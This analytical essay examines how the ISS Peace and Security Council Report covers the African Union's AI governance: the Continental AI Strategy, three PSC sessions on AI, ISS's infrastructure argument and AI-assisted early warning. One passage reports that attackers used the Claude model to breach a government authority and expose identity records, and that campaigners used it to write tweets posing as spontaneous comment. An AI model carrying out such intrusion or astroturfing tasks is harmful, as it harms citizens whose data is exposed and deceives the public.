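# ISS Africa's PSC Report on the African Union's governance of artificial intelligence

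## What is the PSC Report, and how much has it written about AI?

The PSC Report is a periodical about the Peace and Security Council (PSC) of the 55-member African Union (AU), the body through which African states try to prevent and end conflicts on the continent. It is published by the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a research institute in Pretoria. The AU took up artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, when the PSC held its first session on the subject in June and the AU's foreign ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding plan for 2025 to 2030, in July. The PSC discussed AI again in March 2025 and April 2026. ISS has commented on some of this in a handful of articles in several outlets.

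### The institute

Jakkie Cilliers and PB Mertz founded ISS in 1991 as the Institute for Defence Policy, with a staff of three. Cilliers was a former lieutenant colonel who had left the South African army for political reasons. The institute's early work was mostly on South Africa's transition from apartheid. It took its present name in 1996 and then turned to the rest of the continent, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How we work*. It is a non-profit trust with regional offices in Addis Ababa, Dakar, Nairobi and Yaoundé. Its *Annual Review 2024* reports a staff of 135 from 20 African countries and 342.5 million rand in donations, nearly all of that year's income.

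AI is a recent interest for the institute. The annual review covers coups, piracy, policing, climate and many other subjects, but no project on AI. The institute's description of its work now includes "digital & AI-driven risks", at the end of a list that starts with violent extremism and organised crime.

### Who decides what in the African Union

The Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, is the highest organ and can give the others orders. In February 2026, for example, it directed the chairperson of the AU Commission to select five experts, one from each region, to work on a common foreign policy, as ISS reported in issue 185 of its *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026). The Executive Council, the ministerial organ below the Assembly, endorsed the AI strategy.

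The Commission, the AU's secretariat, drafts policy and carries out decisions. Its commissioners each run a department, and AI concerns two of them. The commissioner for infrastructure and energy is responsible for technology, while the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security deals with the PSC. Both were due to speak when the PSC discussed AI in March 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), a preview by a separate research organisation.

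The AU Peace and Security Council (PSC) has 15 member states. It started work in May 2004 and has five subcommittees, according to issue 180 of ISS's *Peace & Security Council Report* (2025). It records each session's decisions and requests in a communiqué, and its *Communiqué* (2024) on AI is three pages long. The PSC is easily confused with the UN Security Council, a separate body that it meets every year. The AI strategy and the security decisions on AI come from different organs, and the Commission has to carry out both.

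### The periodical

The PSC Report comes out in numbered issues, usually of five articles. *Peace and Security Council Report No 186*, from 2026, is typical. It has articles on mediation in Libya, elections in Guinea and the safety of AU peacekeepers, plus an interview about how the West African bloc ECOWAS does early warning, which means gathering and analysing information to detect a conflict before it starts. The lead article is headlined "PSC agenda: thematics are crowding out urgent country crises". This complaint presumably covers AI sessions, which are thematic, although the headline doesn't mention AI. Older issues were more like reference sheets. Issue 96 of the *Peace and Security Council Report*, for example, gave the name of the PSC's chairperson at the time and had regular sections for the agenda, country situations and insights from Addis Ababa.

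Many of the articles are about how the AU is run, such as the length of PSC members' terms or the restructuring of the Commission. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the readers are people who work with the AU (ambassadors, desk officers, donors' staff) rather than the general public. The annual review reports 2 million page views for the whole ISS website in 2024 and 1.4 million views for ISS Today, the institute's daily commentary, but gives no separate figure for the PSC Report.

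ISS also publishes online articles as *PSC Insights*. The *PSC Insights* index lists the author of a 1 April 2026 article as "PSC Report" rather than a named analyst, so it is hard to know whose judgement the article reflects.

The Dutch and Danish governments pay for the periodical. The Hanns Seidel Foundation of Germany also funded it directly as late as *Peace and Security Council Report No 178*. In issue 186 the foundation appears only as a member of the ISS Partnership Forum, the group of donors that supports the institute as a whole. The other members listed are the European Union, the Open Society Foundations and the governments of the Netherlands, Denmark, Ireland, Norway and Sweden. None of these donors is African, so the PSC Report does not depend on money from the African Union, the organisation it covers.

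### What ISS has published on AI

Six pieces make up the ISS output on AI in Africa from late 2024 to October 2026, as far as searches of its pages and of sites that reprint it bring them up:

- Late 2024, ISS Today: *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa* is a case for South African rules on AI that put human security first. It appeared between the publication of the country's AI roadmap in October and the end of the year.
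- 16 April 2025, ISS Today: Karen Allen wrote *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists*, on what AI does to journalism and how newsrooms could train for it.
- October 2025, Policy Brief 203: Emmaculate Asige Liaga, an ISS researcher, covered young Africans' use of AI and other digital tools for peacebuilding in *Advancing youth-led peacebuilding through digital technologies in Africa*.
- After 16 April 2026, PSC Insights: *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* takes the PSC's third AI session as its starting point and asks whether Africa can control AI without the power supply and computing to run it.
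- 2026, the blog of the institute's African Futures programme: *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* is about autocrats who use AI to spread flattering illusions.
- 13 October 2026, ISS analysis reprinted by allAfrica: Allen again, with *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), on what a threat report by the American AI company Anthropic means for the continent.

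Allen and Christopher Nehring's longer study, *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (2025), does not belong on the list because the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published it.

Most of this is about people misusing AI, and the AU is marginal to it. Allen's October 2026 article, for example, reports that attackers used Anthropic's model Claude against a North African government's technology authority and exposed more than 300,000 national identity records. It also reports that campaigners in Kenya used Claude to write tweets, in batches of 50, that would pass for spontaneous comment. The article mentions the AU when it cites a figure from the AU's development agency, that some 45 African governments now run digital public services. The South African article doesn't mention the Continental AI Strategy or the PSC at all, although it came out months after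 both had dealt with AI.

The remaining two pieces, the PSC Insights article and Liaga's policy brief, deal directly with AU decisions on AI. Liaga mistakenly dates the Executive Council's approval of the strategy to 2025. The AU dates it to July 2024, and her own endnote cites the published document under August 2024. The brief carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of ISS, so its recommendations are best credited to Liaga.

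### How much is that?

Only the infrastructure article comes from the PSC Report, and it seems to have been an online piece. Its headline is not in the contents of issues 184 (April 2026), 185 (May 2026) or 186, where an article prompted by a mid-April session would most likely appear. It could still have been included in a later issue.

The numbered issues otherwise don't cover AI, at least in their headlines. Eleven issues published from around the PSC's twentieth anniversary in 2024 to the middle of 2026 have 56 headlines, none of them about AI (Nos 167, 169, 172, 176, 178, 180, 181, 182, 184, 185 and 186).

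The PSC has not given AI much time either, so the lack of AI articles in those 56 is weak evidence of neglect. Three of the 126 sessions from the 1214th to the 1339th were about AI (the 1214th, 1267th and 1339th). If the PSC Report had given every session equal weight, one or perhaps two of the 56 articles would have been about AI. Zero is a bit low but could easily be chance, and including the online article brings the total to roughly the expected level. The count supports only the narrower conclusion that ISS did not treat AI as deserving a larger share of the periodical than the PSC gave it of its sessions.

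The count leaves out nine issues in the same range (168, 170, 171, 173 to 175, 177, 179 and 183). Issues 170 and 171 are probably the most important omissions because, judging by the issues around them, they came out in the months after the first AI session. The count also relies on headlines, which can miss discussion of AI within an article. Two of the 56 articles are about early warning, where officials hope to use AI, and either could discuss it at length without mentioning it in the title.

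ISS Today may cover AI slightly more often. Polity, a South African site, reprints ISS articles on its *Institute for Security Studies* page. Of the ten listed there from 5 to 19 October 2026, one was on AI, though this is a small sample.

Amani Africa, a separate organisation that previews PSC sessions, is a better source on the PSC's individual AI sessions. It previewed all three, in *Looking into the future* (2024), in its March 2025 preview and in *Artificial Intelligence: Governance, Peace and Security in Africa*. In June 2026 its founding director Solomon Ayele Dersso and researcher Previne Habu followed up with *From Optimism to AI Realism*. ISS writers also draw on Amani Africa's work. The South African article cites it on deepfakes, and Liaga cites it on the June 2024 session. The two sources are easy to confuse, and Amani Africa also publishes a *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* (2026),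 whose title could be mistaken for the PSC Report's.

The other organization with a similar name is Security Council Report, a body in New York that publishes a *Monthly Forecast* and a series called *What's in Blue*. It covers the UN Security Council, including many of the same African wars. A careless search returns both because the PSC Report's full name, "Peace and Security Council Report", contains "Security Council Report".

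### ISS as a participant

ISS has also taken part in the AU discussions it writes about. In May 2025 the AU Commission, the Ethiopian government and ISS jointly held a high-level policy dialogue in Addis Ababa on how Africa should develop and regulate AI, as the AU announced in *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment*. People from more than 40 African countries attended. The Ethiopian agency ENA's *African Nations Collaborations in AI Key to Unlocking its Potential for Dev't* (2025) dates the panel on AI adoption to 17 May.

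Fonteh Akum, then executive director of ISS, sat on that panel with Ethiopia's foreign minister and the AU's infrastructure commissioner. The AU's account, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, reports Akum as saying that Africa, as the youngest continent, must create AI and use it to its own advantage. He also moderated a second panel, with speakers from Britain, the United Arab Emirates, China and Brazil. Akum stepped down on 30 April 2026, according to *ISS announces leadership transition*. The Global Democracy Coalition's *Carnegie Endowment welcomes Fonteh Akum as the new director* records that he went on to direct the Africa programme of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

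In April 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council acknowledged the dialogue's outcomes in the communiqué of its third AI session. It credited Ethiopia and the AU Commission as organisers, but not ISS. ISS then published its PSC Insights article about that session without mentioning the dialogue or its role as co-convener.

ISS has other ties to the AU. In 2024 the PSC's secretariat asked it to run induction training for two of the Council's committees, according to the annual review. An AU envoy, Mohamed Ibn Chambas, chairs the institute's Advisory Council. Liaga's brief grew out of a session that ISS held with the AU Commission, the UN Development Programme and the peacebuilding organisation Inclusive Peace, and she thanks an AU official for guidance during the review.

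Access of this kind is partly how ISS gets its information, and it doesn't prove that ISS softens its criticism. Its editors can be blunt about the AU. Issue 180 opens with the question of whether the PSC's subcommittees are "delivering results or drifting along", and issue 181 opens with the verdict that reform of the Commission "needs a rethink". The coverage of AI is less blunt. The infrastructure article calls the norm-setting of the PSC and the Commission "commendable" and locates the problems in electricity, hardware and money. That may well be right, but the article should have mentioned that ISS had co-hosted an AI conference a year earlier with the organisation it was praising.

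## What has the African Union decided about AI?

The African Union has produced one general plan for AI, the Continental AI Strategy, and three sets of requests about AI and security. The strategy does not bind member states, and the PSC has only urged or asked them to act. The PSC has given firmer instructions to the AU Commission, which has set up the expert group the PSC wanted. But as of April 2026, the Commission had not finished the common African position that the PSC first requested in June 2024.

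### The Continental AI Strategy

The Executive Council endorsed the African Union's AI strategy in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July 2024. Ministers for communication had asked for a working group on AI in 2019, and their committee approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023. The Executive Council then told the Commission to speed up, and the full text followed within eight months. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work, with technical help from UNESCO.

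The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly a development plan. Its summary lists five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities (electricity, computing, data and skills), cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. The main text adds a sixth, governance and regulation.

Fifteen action areas fall under these. Four cover the use of AI in government, in priority sectors such as farming and health, in private firms, and in start-ups. Another four cover what Africans need to build and judge AI: data and computing, skills, research, and media literacy. The other seven are regulation, ethical principles, technical safety standards, investment, regional cooperation, Africa's part in global AI governance, and partnerships with other regions.

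The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members should set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money, and create an advisory board and centres of excellence. By that schedule, this preparatory phase is almost over. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in 2028. The chapter on implementation has no budget, and the AU left the details to a five-year plan that the Commission was to write.

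The AU wants five things from member states:

- a national AI strategy, with bodies to govern AI
- more AI specialists, and policies that keep them in Africa
- a declaration that AI is a national priority, with domestic money behind it
- support for start-ups and for young people's digital skills
- flexible rules on the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

All of this comes under the heading "A Call for Action". Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the strategy at home, but the implementation chapter has no ratification procedure and no penalty for a government that does nothing. By contrast, the Malabo Convention, the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. It took nine years to enter into force, from 2014 to June 2023, which may be one reason the AU started on AI with something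 that needs no ratification.

The strategy's lack of legal force matters most for its boldest ideas. One is a regional AI ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to develop large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies. Without a law giving the board authority, developers would not have to apply.

### Does the strategy ignore war?

The section on safety and security names autonomous weapons and the "broader weaponisation of AI" as risks. It also describes how AI could start a fight by accident. An AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its readiness, the other sees this and does the same, and each now has a real reason to fear the other. This is a good point, and an awkward one for the PSC, which has wanted AI for early warning at all three of its sessions. The communiqués of 2024 and 2026 do not mention the risk.

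But the criticism that the strategy leaves armed conflict largely unaddressed is mostly right. Military AI gets two short paragraphs and some scattered mentions in a document of more than 60 pages. The African Union responds to the risk with an expert group, awareness-raising, an annual conference and a centre of excellence. The centre's remit covers digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, but not the battlefield. The section doesn't cover drones, international humanitarian law (the law of war) or human control of weapons.

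The chapter on priority sectors also has no recommendations for peace and security, though the strategic objectives list it with farming, education and health among the sectors that should adopt AI. The chapter's recommendations are for farming, health, education and climate.

The drafters could reasonably leave military AI to the AU's security bodies, because five weeks before the Accra meeting the PSC had asked the Commission for a separate framework on it. Whether that justifies the omission depends on what the PSC and the Commission did next.

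### The PSC's three sessions

The AU Peace and Security Council (PSC) held its 1214th session, its first on AI, on 13 June 2024. Rebecca Amuge Otengo, Uganda's ambassador to the AU, chaired the open session, which was held for the PSC's twentieth anniversary. The communiqué lists nine tasks for the AU Commission. Some, such as bringing AI into "all peace processes", are so broad that it would be hard to tell when the Commission had completed them. Others are specific, including a study of AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development, and a framework for the responsible use of AI in military operations. The PSC also told the Commission's political affairs and infrastructure departments to set up an advisory group, and asked for options for governing AI across the continent.

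At the same session the PSC requested two common African positions, which are stances that member states should defend in international negotiations. It asked the Commission to write one on AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development. The other, on how humanitarian law applies to AI in armed conflict, went to a special rapporteur of the AU Commission on International Law, a separate body of legal advisers.

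The communiqué sets a fixed interval only for reports to the PSC, which are due every six months. It also implies a deadline for the Commission's common position, which the PSC wanted "in light of" the UN Summit of the Future, held that September.

Nasser Bourita, Morocco's foreign minister, chaired the PSC's 1267th session by videoconference on 20 March 2025. It was the council's first ministerial session on AI. According to Morocco's foreign ministry, Bourita said that eight of the 15 members took part, though he may have been counting ministers rather than delegations.

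Amani Africa's digest of the session lists many new requests. The ministers wanted the Commission to draft an African Charter on AI, with a section on peaceful uses, and to develop early-warning systems that detect radicalisation, community violence and emerging conflicts. They also called for a continental forum, a fund, training programmes, a centre of excellence, an academy, a yearly conclave and a body, such as an "AU Watch Centre", to monitor AI's effects on security. The digest gives no date for any of these.

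Amani Africa criticised the outcome, with good reason. The ministers called for an African regulatory framework but did not acknowledge the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU had endorsed eight months earlier. They also left out the study, the military framework and the six-monthly reports, and gave no sign that they had dropped them. The two communiqués therefore left it unclear whether the Commission still had to carry out the earlier tasks.

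The 1339th session, on 16 April 2026, corrected some of this. Gedion Timothewos, Ethiopia's foreign minister, chaired it, again online, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). The AU Peace and Security Council welcomed the strategy and asked member states to carry it out faster, including by writing national strategies. It also revived the study. The communiqué goes well beyond the council's usual work on ceasefires and peacekeeping, for example by supporting data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code.

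The April 2026 communiqué contains no deadlines. The table compares the main requests from the three sessions, using Amani Africa's digest for March 2025. Most of the requests are tasks for the Commission, but the April 2026 wording on a charter is not addressed to anyone.

| Subject | June 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of AI's impact | "as soon as possible" | no mention | "expedite the finalization" |
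| Common African Position on AI, peace and democracy | "expeditiously" | repeat of the request | expedite and submit to the PSC |
| Framework for military AI | new request | no mention | no request |
| Reports to the PSC | every six months | regular updates | "periodic reports" |
| AI in early warning | promote its use | develop and integrate systems | "progressively integrate" tools |
| African Charter on AI | none | new request | "frameworks/charter", no drafter |
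| African Fund for AI | none | new request | expedite, "following due process" |
| Centre of excellence | none | "imperative to establish" | "explore" |

The wording mostly gets softer from left to right, and some of that is probably sensible. The PSC is a security organ and presumably cannot create a continental investment fund by itself, which would explain the phrase "following due process". The loss of the military framework is harder to defend, because military AI is the part of the subject most clearly within the PSC's mandate.

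### What happened to the requests?

Youssouf (2025), in *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, told the ministers at the 1267th session that the AI Advisory Group had held its first meeting that month, nine months after the PSC requested the group. Its chairperson, Samson Itodo, spoke at the 2024 session for YIAGA Africa, a civil society organisation. He briefed the PSC in April 2026, and by then the group had made progress on a policy brief about AI, peace, security and governance.

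The Advisory Group also has a part in the common position. In March 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council held a session on women's leadership that was partly about AI. According to Amani Africa's April 2026 digest, the Council asked the Commission, and the Advisory Group in particular, to include issues relating to women in the position.

There is no public record of the six-monthly reports. Under the 2024 schedule, the Commission was due to submit three by the April 2026 session. The communiqué from that session mentions Itodo's briefing and progress on the policy brief, but no earlier report. The Commission may have reported in private, and the briefing could count as a report. But the PSC would have had little reason to replace "every six months" with "periodic" if the original schedule had worked.

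The Common African Position is under way but late. The summit that made it urgent took place in September 2024, and nineteen months later the PSC was still pressing the Commission to finish. The delay isn't due to an inability to agree on such subjects, since in January 2024 the PSC adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, which is related and also contentious. The April 2026 communiqué does not mention the separate position on humanitarian law and AI in armed conflict, and there seems to be no public record of it since the PSC requested it.

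There is also no public trace of a draft African Charter on AI. Drafting one was a definite task for the Commission in March 2025, but a year later the PSC only advocated the "progressive development" of "frameworks/charter", which leaves unclear whether it still wants a charter. This matters because the AU's best-known charters are treaties, and a treaty could bind states, which the strategy can't. A treaty would also be slow to take effect. If the AU adopted one in 2027 and ratification took as long as it did for the Malabo Convention, it would enter into force in 2036.

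Dersso and Habu suggest a possibly quicker approach, which is to build a single framework for AI governance across the whole AU on its existing human rights, data protection and cybersecurity law. They also think the PSC should look at how to use the commitments states have already made under the Malabo Convention. They worry that separate AU bodies are producing separate AI policies. Ministers overlooked the AU's own strategy at the 1267th session, which is good evidence for that worry.

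Morocco is more positive about progress since 2025. At the 1339th session, Bourita claimed that the recommendations from Morocco's session had made notable progress, according to Afeznaoui's *Morocco’s FM Joins AU Peace and Security Talks* (2026). His main example was the African Declaration on AI, which includes plans for a continental fund. The PSC's communiqué from the same day gives little support for his claim. It does not mention the declaration, and in it the PSC asks the Commission to move faster on the fund. At the same session, Algeria's minister for start-ups, Noureddine Ouadah, called for an integrated continental framework for AI governance, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026), which suggests he did not think the AU already had one.

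### From optimism to realism?

Dersso and Habu argue that the PSC began to shift from optimism about AI to realism at its 1339th session. Their main evidence for the optimism is a line in the 2024 communiqué about AI's potential contribution to peace, democracy and development. Their evidence for the realism is the PSC's emphasis in 2026 on African control of AI, African languages and human control over how AI is used.

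The communiqués support the PSC Report on Africa's capacity. In 2024 the PSC wanted "equal access" to AI products and services for poorer countries, but did not mention electricity or computing power. In 2026 it named both as gaps, asked the Commission to consider "capacity constraints" when adding AI to the early warning system, and wanted Africa to "shape and control its AI technology". This is a real change, but it is perhaps better described as a move from access to control, since a government can be very optimistic about AI and still want to own it.

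The contrast is much weaker on the dangers of AI. The 2024 communiqué already covered AI-generated false information, human rights law, data protection and the use of AI in war. It was the more practical of the two on war, because the PSC asked particular bodies to write rules. In 2026 the PSC expressed concern about weaponisation and endorsed "meaningful human control", but asked nobody to turn either into military rules. Amani Africa noticed part of this in its digest, faulting the PSC for not going far enough on autonomous weapons, drone warfare and algorithmic targeting. It also found that the PSC had said too little about jobs, surveillance and data centres' use of energy and water.

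The 2025 session combined optimism with concern, so it isn't a clear midpoint between the other two either. Youssouf told the ministers that AI "currently plays a pivotal role in preventing conflicts", which is about as optimistic as anything in the 2024 communiqué. In the same speech he warned that unchecked AI would worsen Africa's existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. AU officials seem to have held both views throughout. The main change by 2026 was that the PSC had begun to write down what Africa would need to build AI for itself.

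### The November 2026 retreat with the European Union

AI has since become a subject of the PSC's talks with the EU. On 5 November 2026 the PSC and its EU counterpart, the Political and Security Committee, opened their ninth annual joint retreat in Addis Ababa. AI governance in relation to peace and security was one of four agenda items, according to a Capital FM story carried by allAfrica (2026). The others were maritime security, terrorism, and women, peace and security.

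The two councils held their formal annual meeting the next day, according to the *Joint Communiqué* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The PSC had wanted a common African position on AI for such meetings, so that African states would speak with one voice to outsiders. The African side discussed AI with the Europeans without a common position, unless the Commission had finished the text after April and not published it.

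## What does ISS say the African Union lacks to carry out its AI plans?

In the PSC Insights article, ISS argues that the main thing missing is infrastructure, because Africa can't control AI while it lacks the electricity, internet connections and computers to build and run it. This argument is fairly convincing for large AI models but much less so for AI rules. The PSC Report's articles on the Council itself, which are not about AI, describe another shortcoming, which is that governments often know about a danger and don't act.

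### The infrastructure argument

ISS first credits the AU for its rules, describing the Malabo Convention and the Continental AI Strategy as Africa's roadmap to AI sovereignty. It says the AI Advisory Group should put this agenda into practice. The group has five members, one from each AU region, and a mandate from 2024 to 2028. ISS summarises its aims as norms for safe AI, African control over data and disinformation, and AI tools that help anticipate conflict.

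ISS then reports an objection from policymakers and experts, whom it doesn't name: the AU is trying to regulate something that Africa does not own. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI sovereignty is the ability to "develop, host, regulate and use AI systems with meaningful autonomy".
2. AI needs four layers of infrastructure, which are electricity, computing hardware, cooling and buildings, and connectivity with data. ISS takes this list from an unnamed IT expert.
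3. Africa is short of these, so it depends on American, Chinese and European firms and on data centres in the Middle East.
4. The owners of those systems could use their control for political or economic ends, and AI needs sensitive data on health, finance, biometrics and security.
5. Without massive state and private investment, the AU's governance ambitions "will remain aspirational".

ISS first recommends Grand Inga, a proposed hydropower project on the Congo River. It also wants wider internet access and suggests providing it through the AU's existing infrastructure programme. ISS says the money should come from member states and African companies, because it considers home-grown investment "the only path to meaningful sovereignty".

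Only the first three figures in the table have a source, and one of those sources is another part of ISS.

| Figure in the ISS article | Source that ISS names |
|---|---|
| Africa has 3% of world electricity generation and installed capacity | International Energy Agency (IEA) |
| South Africa and North Africa have 65% of the African power system and under 20% of the population | apparently also the IEA |
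| 600 million Africans have no electricity | African Futures, an ISS programme |
| 543 million will still have none "on current trends" (no year) | none |
| 34% of Africans had internet access in 2023, against 66% worldwide | none |
| Large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each | none |
| Infrastructure needs are $130–170 billion a year, and investment is $80 billion | none |
| Closing the energy gap alone takes $64 billion a year by 2030 | none |
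| Grand Inga would have 43,200 megawatts of capacity, against an average African need of 110,000 | none |

### Do the figures hold up?

The figures on access are about right. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a survey of 99 AU documents for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, quotes a 2024 document that puts the number of Africans without electricity at about 590 million. Liaga's policy brief for ISS cites the UN's telecommunication agency, which found that 38% of Africans and 68% of people worldwide were online in 2024. ISS could have used these newer numbers, but the gap is about 30 percentage points in both sets of figures. The AU and ISS could both have taken their electricity figures from the IEA, so the agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it appears.

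The power figures are less reliable. The world generated roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and Africa's 3% share works out to an average of about 106,000 megawatts. The 110,000 megawatts that ISS calls Africa's "average need" is therefore close to what the continent already produces, so it can't include a proper supply for the 600 million people who have none. ISS also compares this average with Grand Inga's maximum capacity, which overstates how much of the need the dam could meet, because no dam runs at full power all year.

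The same arithmetic weakens the claim that Africa's power supply cannot reliably meet the needs of a large language model. A 100-megawatt data centre would use about 0.1% of the continent's average output. The difficulty is finding a site where the grid can deliver that much power without interruption, and in many places it probably can't. ISS also doesn't distinguish between training a model like ChatGPT, serving it to millions of people, and running a small model for one ministry, which can be done on a single good computer.

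The figures imply a funding shortfall of $50–90 billion a year for infrastructure in general. ISS says AI will need "much more" but doesn't estimate the cost of data centres or chips, so it is hard to know how far away its version of sovereignty is. It mentions the "shrinking financial resources" of African governments and companies but doesn't explain how they would find the money. It also doesn't consider foreign-funded data centres on African soil and under African law, which might provide a good deal of control.

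### Which rules need computing power?

In the body of the article, ISS claims only that a bid for AI sovereignty will be "difficult to sustain" without infrastructure. The line under the headline applies this claim to governance, where it is too strong. A government can forbid its army from using weapons that pick targets without human approval, even if it has no data centre. A health ministry can refuse to buy AI software unless the seller accepts an independent audit. Countries that make no cars still set safety standards for imported ones. Turobov notes that the AU has called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and the merits of such an agreement don't depend on Africa's electricity supply.

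ISS does not answer this objection. It repeats the complaint that the AU is regulating what Africa doesn't own, then treats the lack of ownership as the problem to solve, without asking which rules depend on ownership.

ISS could reasonably have replied that dependence weakens a regulator, because a government whose tax office runs on a foreign company's AI will hesitate to fine that company. Auditing a model also takes access, skilled people and some computing power. ISS comes close to this argument when it warns about the leverage of foreign owners. But the argument is strongest for rules aimed at large suppliers and weak for the rules a state sets for its own soldiers, police and purchasing officers, including the military rules that the PSC asked for in 2024.

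Turobov disputes the order of events, arguing that the AU writes ambitious AI policy because it lacks capacity and hopes that strategies and ethical declarations will attract money and institutions. That may be so, but Turobov gives no example of an AU document that led to a power station or a data centre, and also warns that "ambition without infrastructure" can "collapse into confusion".

### Young people and AI policy

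Liaga agrees in Policy Brief 203 that African AI policy needs better infrastructure, but her main complaint is that young people are "largely absent" from existing frameworks, which she blames on low internet use and weak national planning. The AU treats digital technology and youth peacebuilding as separate subjects. Its 2020 framework on youth, peace and security has little on technology, and the five African countries with national plans on that subject mostly left technology out too.

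Turobov found that AU texts consistently present young Africans as the main agents of AI transformation, and the Continental AI Strategy recommends that states support their digital skills. "Largely absent" is therefore too strong if it means that AU texts ignore young people. The complaint makes more sense if it means that governments plan for them as workers and users but seldom let them help write the rules.

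Liaga's remedies fit that reading. She wants formal youth advisory roles in early warning, and AI review panels that include young experts in human rights and data science. She also wants independent audits for bias when police or peacekeepers use AI, and closer cooperation on AI between the AU Commission's security and technology divisions. These would cost less than a dam, and AU bodies could start on the panels now. But in an endnote to the passage on audits, she assumes that communities "have all the basics for AI to run", so her remedies still depend partly on infrastructure.

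### The Council's own weaknesses

In issue 183 of the *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026), ISS uses "capacity gaps" to mean the Peace and Security Council's (PSC) weak influence over warring parties, its members' poor democratic records, and its reluctance to punish anyone except coup leaders. None of these gaps concerns computers. ISS cites Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, which rates two of the 15 states on the Council from April 2026 as free, five as partly free and eight as not free. The PSC revived its sanctions committee in 2024, 15 years after creating it, but has still not punished those who wreck peace efforts.

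ISS doesn't connect this with AI, but it matters for the infrastructure argument. A repressive government that gains control over data centres and the data in them makes the state more sovereign, but it may also be able to watch its citizens more easily. ISS treats control by African states as a gain throughout the infrastructure article, and its list of risks includes foreign political influence but not domestic surveillance.

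Elsewhere in issue 183, Egypt's ambassador to the AU, Obaida Eldandarawy, writes in a guest column that the PSC examined the governance implications of AI in February 2026, under Egypt's chairmanship. If so, the PSC has discussed AI at least once outside the three sessions devoted to it.

In *PSC agenda*, from issue 186, ISS counted 449 items on the PSC's monthly programmes from January 2023 to June 2026. Thematic subjects made up 56.6% and country situations 22.9%, and the rest were meetings with regional and international bodies. ISS worries that general themes are displacing urgent crises. One reason is that governments resist discussion of their own troubles. ISS cites Cameroon and electoral violence in Tanzania as cases the PSC struggled to take up.

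The figures show that themes dominate, but they do not show that their share is still growing. An earlier Amani Africa study, which ISS cites, already put that share at 56% in 2022. In April to June 2026, which ISS presents as typical of the trend, 15 of 33 items (45%) were thematic, below the average for the whole period.

ISS doesn't mention AI in this article, and AI accounts for little of the pattern it describes, since three sessions are about 1% of the 254 thematic items. But AI does fit the pattern. ISS expects the Council to retreat further into generic themes if states keep invoking sovereignty, and AI in general is a comfortable theme because no ambassador has to defend a government's conduct when it comes up.

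### An example: AI in early warning

Youssouf, the AU Commission's chairperson, called in September 2025 for using AI and big data in early warning, allAfrica reported. Such a system might read news, social media and field reports from the Sahel and flag districts where violence is likely within weeks.

Part of this already exists in West Africa. In *PSC Interview*, Onyinye Onwuka, the acting head of early warning at ECOWAS, explains that field monitors and national centres send in reports while software gathers material from more than 1,000 online sources. Analysts check these sources against each other. ECOWAS has eight working national centres. It lost others when three countries left the bloc, along with some of its formal channels for information from the Sahel. This system would need that information, and a better algorithm would not restore the channels.

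Online data would also underrepresent women and people in rural areas. According to Liaga, 57% of people in African cities used the internet in 2024, compared with 23% in rural areas, and 43% of men used it, compared with 31% of women. A model that relied on posts would detect a riot in a capital much sooner than a land dispute between villages. Language makes this worse, since Google Translate covers only 49 of more than 2,000 African languages, and Facebook's moderation systems failed with Amharic and Tigrinya during Ethiopia's civil war. Text messages, radio and human monitors need little bandwidth and can fill some of the gaps.

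Computing power is probably the smallest problem. Sorting a day's articles and reports takes far less of it than training a large language model, and the AU could run a small open model on its own machines. If it rented a foreign service instead, the ISS warning about sensitive data would apply.

The AU may have more trouble with staff. In *Should the old Continental Early Warning System be restored?*, written after a PSC session in April 2024, ISS describes the effects of merging the AU's political and security departments. The head of the old early warning unit made sure its reports reached the right officials. After the merger, regional desks took over the work and reported to a director with many other programmes to run. Unclear roles and slow hiring then disrupted the flow of information from regional bodies such as ECOWAS. Some of this may have improved since 2024, but an AI system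 would send its alerts through the same reporting chain.

If the system works and flags a district, an analyst has to verify the alert, which Liaga says is already a bottleneck. A desk officer passes it up to the director, and from there it may reach the commissioner and the PSC. The government concerned can object along the way. Onwuka, an ECOWAS official, says that governments sometimes take a warning as criticism and become defensive, that national centres lack dedicated money, and that several agencies often share responsibility for the response. Onwuka doesn't speak for ISS, but these views agree with what ISS writes about the AU.

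### How much is a better warning worth?

Early warning may achieve little if nobody has to act on it. Issue 184 of the *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) looks at the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM), a voluntary AU scheme that reviews how its 45 member countries govern themselves. ISS lists four dangers that the APRM identified early: xenophobic violence in South Africa (in a 2007 review), the tensions behind the war in Tigray (2011), electoral violence in Mozambique (2019) and the imbalance between soldiers and civilians in Sudan (2020). No binding mechanism required the Peace and Security Council to consider these findings or respond to them. ISS concludes that institutional design has replaced analytical capacity as the main challenge.

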